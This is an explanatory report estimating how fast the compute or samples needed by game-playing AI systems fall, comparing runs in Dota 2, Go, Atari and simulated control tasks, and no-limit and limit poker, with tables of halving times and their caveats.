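Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it, and in April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions, OG. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training had by then used 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch using 150 petaflop/s-days.

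OpenAI Five took 5.1 times as much training compute as its later version, Rerun, and Hernandez and Brown round this ratio to 5. A fivefold gain is 2.3 halvings, which over two months gives their halving time of about 25 days. Epoch AI's figures, 6.7 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² operations, have the same ratio because they are the same estimates in different units.

The Dota 2 comparison is between an original training run that OpenAI kept altering and a run without those alterations. The original run lasted ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time the team changed the network, the information it received and the actions it could take, while the game's publisher released new versions with different items, abilities and maps. Starting again after each change would have taken too much training, so the team transferred the old network's skill to a modified one, a procedure they called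 surgery. They performed more than twenty surgeries. One, eight weeks into the run, enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Later ones added items and let the system, instead of a hand-written script, decide when to pay to revive a dead hero.

OpenAI Five spent compute learning versions of Dota 2 that were later replaced, and adapting to each new one. Rerun trained only on the final version, with the final network and settings. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the changing game accounts for part of the extra compute OpenAI Five used, though they couldn't say how much. Both runs used the same basic learning algorithm, but Rerun had the benefit of hindsight, and Berner and colleagues note that it would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run. Better settings count as algorithmic progress, but the compute saved by not retraining for each new version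 of the game does not.

Batch size, the amount of experience the system processes before each update, may have contributed too. OpenAI Five used batches up to about three times as large as Rerun's. Training with larger batches finishes sooner but uses more compute. In a smaller test of early training, a batch eight times the size reached the same skill only 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as much compute. Part of the gap between the runs could therefore reflect how much extra compute OpenAI was willing to use to save time.

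Other errors make the gain look too small. Rerun ended up much stronger than OpenAI Five, winning over 98% of games against it, so it must have reached OpenAI Five's level with less than 150 petaflop/s-days. The figure for OpenAI Five also omits any training before the last time the team chose to start afresh, and Berner and colleagues advise taking it "with a large grain of salt". For both runs, they counted only the compute used to update the network, which was about 30% of the total by cost. Most of the rest was used to run the games and choose the system's moves.

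The dates are also in doubt. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun, 12 June in the main text and 12 July in an appendix. Rerun began on 18 May and took two months, so it must have ended in July, three months after the match against OG. One could also argue that the original method dates from the start of the first run, since turning it into the method used for Rerun took ten months of work.

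| Dates used for the fivefold gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Match against OG to 12 June 2019 | 60 days | 26 days |
| Match against OG to 12 July 2019 | 90 days | 39 days |
| Start of first run to start of Rerun | 322 days | 4.6 months |

The last row is no more correct than the others, because OpenAI Five benefited from many of the improvements as they arrived. But the choice of dates alone changes the halving time by a factor of five.

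Hernandez and Brown's warning about short periods and single research groups applies to both the Go and the Dota 2 figures. They place these rates in "a different regime" from those for image recognition and translation. A single group can make several large savings in its first few months on a problem and then stop working on it, as OpenAI did with Dota 2. We can't tell from only two runs of one system whether the savings would have continued.

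### KataGo and the open Go programs

Go offers a better test, because other groups rebuilt AlphaZero and published how much compute they used. Facebook trained its version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. An early model won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the final model was about 150 Elo points stronger. Volunteers donated the computer time to train Leela Zero, another open program, over several years.

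KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, followed in February 2019. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a fifty-fold reduction in compute compared with ELF OpenGo, whose final model took about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo surpassed that model after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is 53 times less. Wu also counted the network evaluations in self-play, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50. KataGo won 60 to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, so the two are close in strength and the comparison slightly favours ELF OpenGo.

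Comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo is much more reliable than comparing AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero, although *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exaggerates KataGo's improvement over programs like ELF OpenGo as several orders of magnitude. To test where the gain came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength.

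| Technique | What it does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Variable search | Searches deeply on only a quarter of moves, so that games finish sooner | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the failures from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
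| Predicting territory and score | Shows the network which areas it misjudged, and not only who won | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | Points out certain captures and safe areas, and shortens the end of the game | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, these savings come to about 9.1 times, well short of fifty. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because the tests lasted only two days and several techniques helped more as training went on, so part of the gain depended on scale. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation. ELF OpenGo was also a compute-heavy baseline. Its developers used AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts per move, twice AlphaZero's number, so copying AlphaZero's setting alone might have saved close to half the compute.

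Wu also used Leela Zero as a baseline and found KataGo about ten times as efficient, a comparison he considered conservative. Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as KataGo's, which inflated its rating in tests with equal numbers of playouts. Leela Zero had also learned partly from ELF OpenGo's games, and Wu did not count the compute used to generate them. On the other hand, bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

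Calculating halving times from these gains requires a starting date for the older algorithm. The fairest is December 2017, about 15 months before KataGo, because DeepMind had by then published the methods that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero reproduced. Using ELF OpenGo's own publication date would give an absurdly short halving time, since its paper came out in the same month as KataGo's.

| Gain over AlphaZero's method | Size | Halving time over 15 months |
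|---|---|---|
| KataGo against ELF OpenGo | 50 times | 2.7 months |
| The same, if 800 playouts would have halved ELF OpenGo's cost | 25 times | 3.2 months |
| KataGo against Leela Zero | 10 times | 4.5 months |
| Only the techniques that Wu tested | 9.1 times | 4.7 months |

The last row isolates algorithms best, because Wu used the same code and hardware throughout, but it probably understates the gain. A halving time of three to five months is a reasonable reading of the four rows. The 4-month figure from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero falls within that range, though given its inputs, the agreement may be luck. Wu developed KataGo independently of DeepMind and Facebook, which partly answers the objection about a single research group. The rest of the objection still stands, because 15 months is a short period and it came just after a breakthrough had introduced a new method.

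Over the same 15 months, playing compute hardly changed. KataGo's lead over ELF OpenGo with equal playouts was about 70 Elo points. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF OpenGo's playouts adds around 200, so the lead was worth only about a third of a doubling. The lead was small partly because Wu stopped training soon after KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo. Even so, anyone measuring playing compute, as Grace did, would have seen little progress in a period when training compute fell by a factor of ten or more.

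### A longer window

A longer series would have to link these programs to DeepMind's, but their strengths cannot be equated because DeepMind did not release its programs, so no one could play KataGo against them. Tian and colleagues judge their own model "arguably comparable" to the smaller AlphaGo Zero and to AlphaZero, but they do not base this on a match.

Epoch AI's table lists 1.9 × 10²¹ operations for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for KataGo, 37 months later. The ratio of 83 would imply a halving time of about 6 months, but the two figures may cover different parts of the training runs. KataGo's figure cannot include all of its self-play, because Wu's count for the first two days alone is equivalent to 2.5 billion evaluations of a full-sized network, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

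Later versions of KataGo do not extend the series either. By 2022 its networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the original, and were stronger as a result. Calculating a halving time would require knowing how much compute KataGo's newer methods need to reach the 2019 level, which cannot be worked out from the total for a much stronger network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest precedent for training a self-play program with little compute. It cautions that the usefulness of KataGo's methods depends on the game, because the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching each position differs between Go and chess.

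Even if Go training became no more efficient between KataGo's release and the end of 2022, a gain of 9.1 to 50 times over the five years from December 2017 would give a halving time of 11 to 19 months. This is an upper limit, because any further progress in those years would shorten it. Hernandez and Brown had similarly pointed out that a further threefold gain over five years would have been enough for Go to outpace image classification. KataGo exceeded that gain within 15 months, but Dota 2 has no third system with which to repeat the test.

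## Atari games and simulated control tasks

Many research groups have trained agents on the same set of old Atari video games, so Atari has a longer and broader record than Dota 2. In 2021 Dorner used this record to estimate how quickly the amount of play agents need falls, following the approach of Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study but counting frames of play instead of arithmetic operations. The number of frames needed halved every 10 to 18 months. That is close to the 16 months for image classification and far longer than the 25 days for Dota 2, though the Atari figure measures samples rather than compute.

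### The games and the tasks

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program, called an agent, play games written for the Atari 2600 console. The agent sees the screen and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. In 2015 DeepMind's agent DQN (deep Q-network) played 49 of these games. A follow-up added eight more, and the resulting 57 games became the standard set.

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

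(agent's points − random play's points) / (human's points − random play's points)

The human figure is the average score of professional game testers after about two hours of practice. On the normalised scale, random play scores 0% and the testers' average is 100%. If random play earns 10 points and the testers average 110, an agent with 60 points scores 50%. The testers were well below the best human players, whose world records have a median normalised score of 4,400%.

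Dorner used the median score across the 57 games because a few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean. However, an agent can learn nothing in ten games and still have a high median.

In the control tasks, an agent moves a simulated body in MuJoCo, a physics engine. In five tasks from the rllab and OpenAI Gym collections, the agent must make the body move forward. The bodies are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant", and humanoids with and without arms. The agent receives the body's state directly from the simulator. Four more tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite: walking, running, spinning a hinged object with a finger, and catching a ball in a cup. In these tasks the agent receives only pixels, so it must also learn to infer the body's state from images.

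### Matching an earlier agent

Dorner read the data off training curves in published papers rather than training agents. These curves plot an agent's score against the number of frames it has played. For each agent, Dorner recorded the number of frames at which its curve first reached the median score of a fixed earlier agent. Thirteen Atari agents had usable curves. The main estimate comes from a line fitted through the best result so far at each publication date.

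Four agents served as the fixed target. DQN learns to predict the future score that each action will bring, and trains on random batches of stored experience. Double DQN (DDQN) corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate these scores. Dueling DQN separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds. C51, from 2017, predicts a range of possible future scores and their probabilities instead of a single average.

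The table gives the halving time in samples for each target under the main fit and three alternatives. One alternative uses only the dates on which the record improved. The other two treat the record as a continuous series of steps up to a chosen end date.

| Fit | Matching DQN | Matching DDQN | Matching Dueling DQN | Matching C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit | 10.8 months | 9.9 months | 15.4 months | 17.8 months |
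| Improvements only | 8.2 months | 6.5 months | 14 months | 1.2 months |
| Continuous, to November 2019 | 10.4 months | 10.6 months | 13.8 months | 25.6 months |
| Continuous, to August 2020 | 12.2 months | 12.8 months | 17 months | 42.6 months |

Much of the difference between targets comes from when each series starts. A series can begin only once some agent has reached the target score. The DQN series therefore starts in February 2015 and includes a rush of improvements that year. The C51 series starts in 2017, so a later period without progress makes up a larger share of it.

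For C51, the record changed only once in three years. A line fitted only to the improvements connects two nearby dates and gives a halving time of 1.2 months. Including the years without improvement gives 42.6 months, 17 of which come from moving the end date by nine months. Dorner suggests that one noisy measurement may have set a record that later agents could not beat. The C51 figure of 18 months is therefore very weak evidence, while the DQN figure of 11 months barely changes with the method.

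The DQN estimate could still somewhat overstate the rate of progress. Training curves usually fell short of the scores that the same papers reported for finished agents, and DQN's curve had the second-largest shortfall, which makes the starting point look worse than it was. Early researchers also tuned their agents for the final score and had little reason to save frames. If later researchers cared more about using fewer frames, part of the trend reflects a change of goal.

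### Why the record stood still after 2018

The most sample-efficient agent in the 57-game series dates from 2018, although Dorner followed the literature until August 2020. The apparent lack of progress after 2018 may be partly due to missing data. DeepMind's MuZero reached a median of 731% within 200 million frames in 2019, far above DQN, but no training curve was available, so it is unclear when it passed the older agents' scores. LASER, another strong agent from 2019, improved at an unusually steady rate, so its high final score did not mean that it reached lower scores early.

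Researchers had also turned to goals other than sample efficiency. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from training on 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. The number of frames doubled about every 7 months, faster than sample efficiency improved. Training on each frame also took much less time. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours using much more powerful hardware. The best median score doubled every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but only every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million.

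Other groups worked on learning from very small amounts of play, or on the few games where agents still failed, which barely raises the median. An earlier pause had lasted more than a year and a half before C51 introduced a new family of methods in 2017. The flat stretch after 2018 is therefore poor evidence of a lasting slowdown.

### Control from states and from pixels

Halving times for control from simulator states average 11 months, but they range from 5 to 24. Each task has a lower and a higher target score.

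| Task | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.6 months | 10.9 months |
| Half-cheetah | 8.8 months | 7.3 months |
| Humanoid | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Hopper | 24 months | 8 months |
| Ant | 16.4 months | 11.6 months |

The higher target gives the shorter halving time in all five control tasks, as expected from Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about hard targets. On Atari, targets set by later and stronger agents mostly give longer halving times, so there is no simple correction for the choice of target. The control series also has a break in 2019, when Dorner switched from one version of the simulated tasks to results that used a newer or unspecified version.

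For control from pixels, the average halving time is 5 months. This figure is based on little more than two and a half years of results, because the DeepMind Control Suite appeared only in 2018. Its first agent, D4PG, set a weak starting point, and many of the papers that followed in 2019 were explicitly about using fewer samples, so several years' worth of easy improvements may have been made at once.

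The trend cannot last long. Dorner calculated that if it continued, within six and a half years agents would need only one sample to learn the walking task, which is unlikely to be possible.

### Saving samples by spending compute

Training compute is roughly the number of samples multiplied by the compute spent on each. Suppose the number of samples halves every *T*<sub>S</sub> months, while compute per sample doubles every *T*<sub>K</sub> months. The halving time for training compute, *T*, is then given by

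1/*T* = 1/*T*<sub>S</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>K</sub>

If the number of samples needed halves every 11 months and compute per sample doubles every 24 months, training compute halves every 20 months. If compute per sample instead doubles every 11 months, training compute stays constant.

Researchers can easily use more computation to reduce the game experience an agent needs, because an agent that stores its experience can train on it repeatedly. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, did this with Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Standard Rainbow updates its network once every four steps, where a step is one decision by the agent and lasts four frames. Kielak's version makes eight updates at every step, or 32 times as many.

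Dorner reports that such retuning raised Rainbow's sample efficiency more than tenfold, and elsewhere cites the 32-fold rise in compute per sample. Kielak's results on 26 games show that both figures apply to the same retuned agent. That agent reached a median score of 20.4% after 100,000 steps. The results for standard Rainbow imply a median of roughly 14% after 1 million steps and 70% after 2 million, so it would have passed 20.4% at about 1.1 million.

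| Version of Rainbow | Steps to reach 20.4% | Updates per step | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 1.1 million | 0.25 | about 280,000 |
| Retuned | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 |

Both versions use the same basic network, and updates account for most of the arithmetic because each one processes a whole batch of stored experience. Retuning therefore cut the number of samples about elevenfold but raised training compute nearly threefold. The same change would appear as more than three halvings in a study of sample efficiency and as a decline in efficiency in a study of training compute.

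Kielak used the retuned Rainbow agent to re-examine SimPLe, a more elaborate agent that its developers had presented as far more sample-efficient than Rainbow. SimPLe learns a model of each game and trains inside it, generating 800,000 artificial steps for every 6,400 real ones. This training also raises the number of updates per real step 126-fold. When Rainbow could make extra updates too, each agent won on half of the 26 games. Rainbow finished training within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak concluded that SimPLe's advantage had come from the additional updates and not from its model of the game.

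### Agents since 2020

Later agents need far fewer samples, but they were built to meet different targets. The hardest target is to beat the human testers on every game. *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first agent to do so, which needed 78 billion frames. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues at DeepMind presented MEME, which needed 390 million. A 200-fold reduction in 30 months is a halving time of about 4 months.

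That rate depends heavily on the slowest games, because an agent reaches the target only when it passes the human score in every game. For individual games, the gain ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. The median gain implies a halving time of nearly 6 months. At 200 million frames, MEME's median score, the measure Dorner tracked, was 848%, below the 1,006% of a 2021 version of MuZero and the 1,077% of another 2021 agent, Muesli.

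Other researchers adopted the Atari 100k benchmark, which SimPLe's developers had proposed. It allows 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, and includes only 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human testers' typical score within this limit. EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will unfold and searches through possible futures before it acts. Its median score was 109%, compared with 96% for DQN after 500 times as much play, but its mean score was lower, at 194% against DQN's 220%.

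*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached human level on the same budget without search. BBF has a much larger network than DQN and makes eight updates per step. Enlarging the network alone had made BBF's predecessor worse. To benefit from the extra size, BBF periodically resets part of what the network has learned, which stops it from fitting its early experience too closely.

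BBF also roughly matched DQN on 55 games after two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues describe the saving as 128-fold in one place and 500-fold in another. Both figures can be approximately right if DQN improved little between 256 hours of play and its full 926 hours.

The table turns these results into pair estimates.

| Agents | Target | Reduction in samples | Period | Halving time in samples |
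|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to EfficientZero | DQN's median on 26 games | 500 times | 81 months | 9 months |
| DQN to BBF | DQN's score on 55 games | 128 to 500 times | 99 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Rainbow to BBF | Rainbow's score after 20 million steps, 55 games | 20 times | 67 months | 16 months |
| Agent57 to MEME | Human level on all 57 games | 200 times | 30 months | 4 months |

The two comparisons with BBF are the most like those in the 2021 study, because they cover nearly all the games and use an average that a few extreme scores cannot dominate. They suggest that progress towards DQN's level continued at about the old rate after the apparent pause.

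Newer Atari 100k records are hard to add because every agent plays for the same two hours, so a new record is a higher score rather than a smaller number of samples. Converting it to a halving time would require knowing at what point in training the new agent passed the old one's score. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names the agent from *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the best on the benchmark. BBF remains a standard point of comparison in 2026. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tests a new agent against it, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) adopts its method of enlarging networks.

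### Small budgets and large ones

The two-hour results should not simply be joined to the older series on 57 games, because the 26 games they cover are not a random selection. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) points out that the benchmark's creators chose games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow performed well. Kapturowski and colleagues add that a two-hour budget discourages work on games that require long exploration. Schwarzer and colleagues confirmed that the other 29 games are considerably harder. However, BBF roughly matched DQN with 500 times less play on both groups of games, so the choice of games does not seem to have inflated that comparison.

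Korkmaz's main objection is that researchers who train agents with little experience have tended to compare them with whichever older agent did best after 200 million frames. This assumes that the best agent with plenty of experience is also the best with little.

A theoretical result shows why this can fail. Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that plays perfectly from the start. For agents whose predictions are weighted sums of *d* features, the best achievable regret over *K* rounds of play grows roughly as

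*d*√*K* + *I*√*d* × *K*

Here *I* measures the error that remains because the features cannot represent the game exactly. The first term comes from learning many features and matters most at the start, while the second comes from the imperfect representation and dominates in the long run.

Suppose a small model has 10 features and an error of 0.1, while a large one has 40 features and an error of 0.01. The small model does better for about the first 14,000 rounds, and the large one does better after that. Korkmaz's general proof that such reversals can occur covers only this simplified kind of agent.

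Korkmaz trained seven older neural-network agents for 100,000 steps, and Dueling DQN, from 2016, had by far the highest median score at 23%. C51 scored 9%, and its successors QR-DQN and IQN scored 8% and 5%, although these newer agents are stronger after 200 million frames. In an earlier paper, an agent called DrQ appeared to beat a version of Rainbow by 82%. DrQ is built on Dueling DQN, and its lead over plain Dueling DQN was only 11%.

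The size of the reversal is less certain than whether it occurred. Dueling DQN had a slightly lower mean score than C51 (29% against 31%). All seven agents also used settings taken from DrQ, which may have suited Dueling DQN better than the others.

Schwarzer and colleagues similarly found that an agent called SR-SPR had a clear lead over its predecessor SPR after 100,000 steps, but the lead had faded by 1 million. BBF kept its advantage over both. A saving measured at one number of steps may therefore shrink or disappear at another.

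### Training compute on Atari

Nobody appears to have published a halving time for training compute on Atari. Ho and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies of algorithmic progress, cite Dorner's work on reinforcement learning, but that work counts samples rather than compute. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defines learning efficiency as score divided by frames, which also ignores the computation done on each frame.

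The sample figure is probably a reasonable guide for the years up to 2018. DQN and standard Rainbow both make one update every four steps, and Dorner notes that the DQN versions that dominate the series kept the same network size. Some improvements required extra compute, however. One of Rainbow's techniques adds random noise to the network's weights, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that in their agent it multiplied the operations per pass by 2.5. The halving time for training compute in those years was therefore probably somewhat longer than 11 months.

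Later agents used far more compute on each sample. BBF matched DQN's final performance at two settings, one of which reuses experience more heavily.

| Agent | Steps per game | Updates per step | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 0.25 | 12.5 million |
| BBF, heavy reuse | 100,000 | 8 | 800,000 |
| BBF, light reuse | under 200,000 | 2 | under 400,000 |

With heavy reuse, samples fell 500-fold but updates only about 16-fold. With light reuse, BBF needed up to twice as many samples as with heavy reuse, but no more than half as many updates. Heavy reuse therefore looks better in a study that measures samples, even though it uses more compute.

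Each update also takes more compute than it did in DQN. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the normal width, which multiplies the arithmetic by about 16 because each layer's inputs and outputs both grow. If the network at normal width would need about as much compute per update as DQN's, BBF with heavy reuse needs the equivalent of 12.8 million DQN updates, slightly more than DQN itself. With light reuse it needs about half as many. On that rough calculation, eight years of research cut the samples needed to match DQN by a factor of hundreds and the training compute by a factor of two at most.

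Eight years of research may have produced ways to save compute that BBF does not show, because BBF was designed to save samples. An agent designed to train with little compute could look very different. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) reports an agent that came close to the original Rainbow's median score with a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours on a single GPU. That agent needed both fewer samples and less training time, although GPU hours also depend on the hardware and on how well the software uses it.

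The closest thing to a compute estimate for recent agents is a comparison of EfficientZero with BBF. The two perform similarly on the 26 games with the same number of samples, so a measure of sample efficiency would show no progress between them. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF used at most a quarter of the GPU-hours. The two papers appeared 18 months apart, so this reduction implies a halving time of at most 9 months. EfficientZero ran for about 8.5 hours on four GPUs (34 GPU-hours), while BBF ran for 10 hours on half a GPU (5 GPU-hours). These figures give a halving time of between 6 and 7 months, without counting the 512 processor cores that EfficientZero also used.

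## Poker

There appears to be no published halving time for poker, but the papers that introduced the main poker programs report how much compute the programs used. Two of the programs are close enough in strength that we can estimate a halving time by comparing their compute. The estimate is under three months if we count only the compute used before play, and longer if we add the compute that the newer program uses to choose its actions.

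Most of this research concerns Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones over four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit hold'em allows any bet up to all of a player's chips.

### Solving a game with hidden cards

The best action in poker depends on which cards the opponent might hold, whereas the best move in chess depends only on the position. The opponent's betting gives only hints about those cards. Players who bet only with strong cards reveal when their hand is strong, so good players vary their actions at random and sometimes bluff.

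Solving a two-player poker game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing strategy if the other did not. If the players take turns to deal, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average to any opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its strongest possible opponent. Researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is a forced opening bet.

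The usual way to approach an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione introduced in 2007. A program plays against itself many times, starting with random play. After each round it calculates, for every decision point, how much better or worse each action would have done than the mix of actions it used. It adds this difference to the action's running total, called its regret. In the next round it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding −20, the program calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds.

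The average of the strategies CFR produces approaches an equilibrium. CFR is practical because it keeps totals for individual actions rather than whole strategies. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ complete strategies that involve no randomness.

*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues) describes a faster version of CFR called CFR+. Its most important change is to reset any negative regret to zero. Suppose an action has a regret of −100 and then starts to gain 5 per round. CFR would not use it for 20 more rounds, but CFR+ would start using it in the next one. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average, updates the two players alternately, and covers the whole game in each round instead of a random sample.

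The proven guarantee for CFR+ is no better than the one for CFR. Halving the error can take four times as many rounds under either guarantee. The large reduction in computation was found in experiments, and Tammelin and colleagues can only partly explain it.

### Limit hold'em and the size of solved games

Researchers at the University of Alberta solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015 using CFR+. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that the game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 cores each and took 68.5 days to complete 1,579 rounds. That is 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core hours.

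The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a person who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not reliably tell it from an exact solution.

CFR+ can reportedly solve games three orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. Such growth in game size is not itself a halving time for compute. In 2005, the largest solved poker game had 3.94 × 10⁶ decision points. Growth from there to 1.38 × 10¹³ is nearly 22 doublings in about nine years, or one every five months.

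The growth in the size of solved poker games does not give a halving time, because both the task and the compute changed. Researchers solved bigger games partly by using bigger computers, and the 2015 computation took 900 core-years, which is a very large amount of compute. Memory was often a tighter limit than compute. Compression cut the storage needed for the 2015 computation from 262 terabytes to 11, which made the solution possible without reducing the number of arithmetic operations.

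Limit hold'em nearly allows a comparison of compute at a fixed exploitability. The Alberta group's programs improved from an exploitability of 298 mbb in 2007 to 37 in 2012 and under 1 in 2014, but Bowling and colleagues list these figures without the compute each program used. *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules* reports that newer variants of CFR converge faster in practice. Solving limit hold'em again with one of them, to the same exploitability, would allow a direct comparison of the compute needed.

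### What the no-limit programs cost

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Programs therefore solve a simplified game that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. Some then follow the resulting strategy, known as a blueprint, by looking up each action in a table. Others use the blueprint as a starting point and search for a better strategy during the hand.

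The table gives the costs that each program's developers report, except for DeepStack's core hours.

| Program | Game | Compute before play | Compute during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | Two players | About 2 million core hours | Table lookup |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players | About 6 million core hours for the blueprint | 50 supercomputer nodes per game |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two players | 11 million solved practice situations, over 1 million core hours | One graphics card, under 5 seconds per decision |
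| Modicum (2018) | Two players | 700 core hours | Four cores, about 20 seconds per hand |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players | 12,400 core hours | Two processors, about 20 seconds per hand |

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built all of these except DeepStack. (Noam Brown is not the Brown of Hernandez and Brown.) *Baby Tartanian8* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) describes a run of about 600 hours on 3,408 cores. The DeepStack row combines two sources. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice situations used to train its neural networks, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018), the paper that introduced Modicum, gives the core hours.

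Libratus used between 6 and 25 million core hours, depending on what we count, a range of about two halvings. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the whole project used 25 million. About 13 million went on experiments and evaluation, 6 million on the blueprint, 3 million on search and 3 million on improving the strategy between days of its match against professionals. Carnegie Mellon University gives 15 million for developing the strategies, which matches no obvious combination of these figures.

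The amount of compute used before play is also a poor guide to strength. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8. The Libratus blueprint took about three times as much compute as its opponent's strategy, but on its own it lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, a statistical tie. With search, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand.

### Modicum against Baby Tartanian8

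Modicum is the best candidate for a pair estimate because it played the same game as Baby Tartanian8 and beat it, by 6 ± 5 mbb per hand. The gain in compute before play is

2,000,000 / 700 ≈ 2,900

which is 11.5 halvings. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* (2016) dates the older program's computation to late autumn, so it took place about 30 months before Modicum's paper of May 2018. The halving time is therefore 30 / 11.5 = 2.6 months. Core hours depend on the speed of the processor, but doubling that speed would remove only one of the 11.5 halvings.

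The larger problem is that Modicum's 700 core hours did not produce a strategy as good as Baby Tartanian8's. Without search, Modicum lost to it by 57 ± 13 mbb per hand. Search made up the difference, so part of the computation moved from preparation to play. Chess estimates avoid this problem because they count the compute used during play.

We can measure the compute for both training and play in core-seconds. If Modicum uses its four cores fully for 20 seconds per hand, it uses 80 core-seconds per hand, while looking up an action in a table takes almost no compute. Modicum's total compute therefore depends on how many hands it plays.

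| Hands played | Modicum's total core hours | Gain over Baby Tartanian8 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 2,900 times | 2.6 months |
| 120,000 (the length of Libratus's match) | 3,400 | 590 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 million | 23,000 | 87 times | 4.7 months |
| 10 million | 223,000 | 9 times | 9.5 months |

After about 90 million hands, the saving would disappear. For a match against people, it remains very large.

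Some of the reduction in compute comes from a better algorithm. A chess program can stop its search after a few moves and estimate how good the position is, but in poker the value of a situation depends on how the opponent responds to the program's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every throw is worth zero on average against an opponent who throws at random. A program that searches against such an opponent might end up always throwing rock, and a real opponent would learn to throw paper.

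Modicum's search instead stops partway through the hand and lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of it. In a test on a smaller game, searching to the end would have meant solving a problem about 10,000 times as large. When Brown and colleagues replaced the choice of strategies with a single estimated value, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8.

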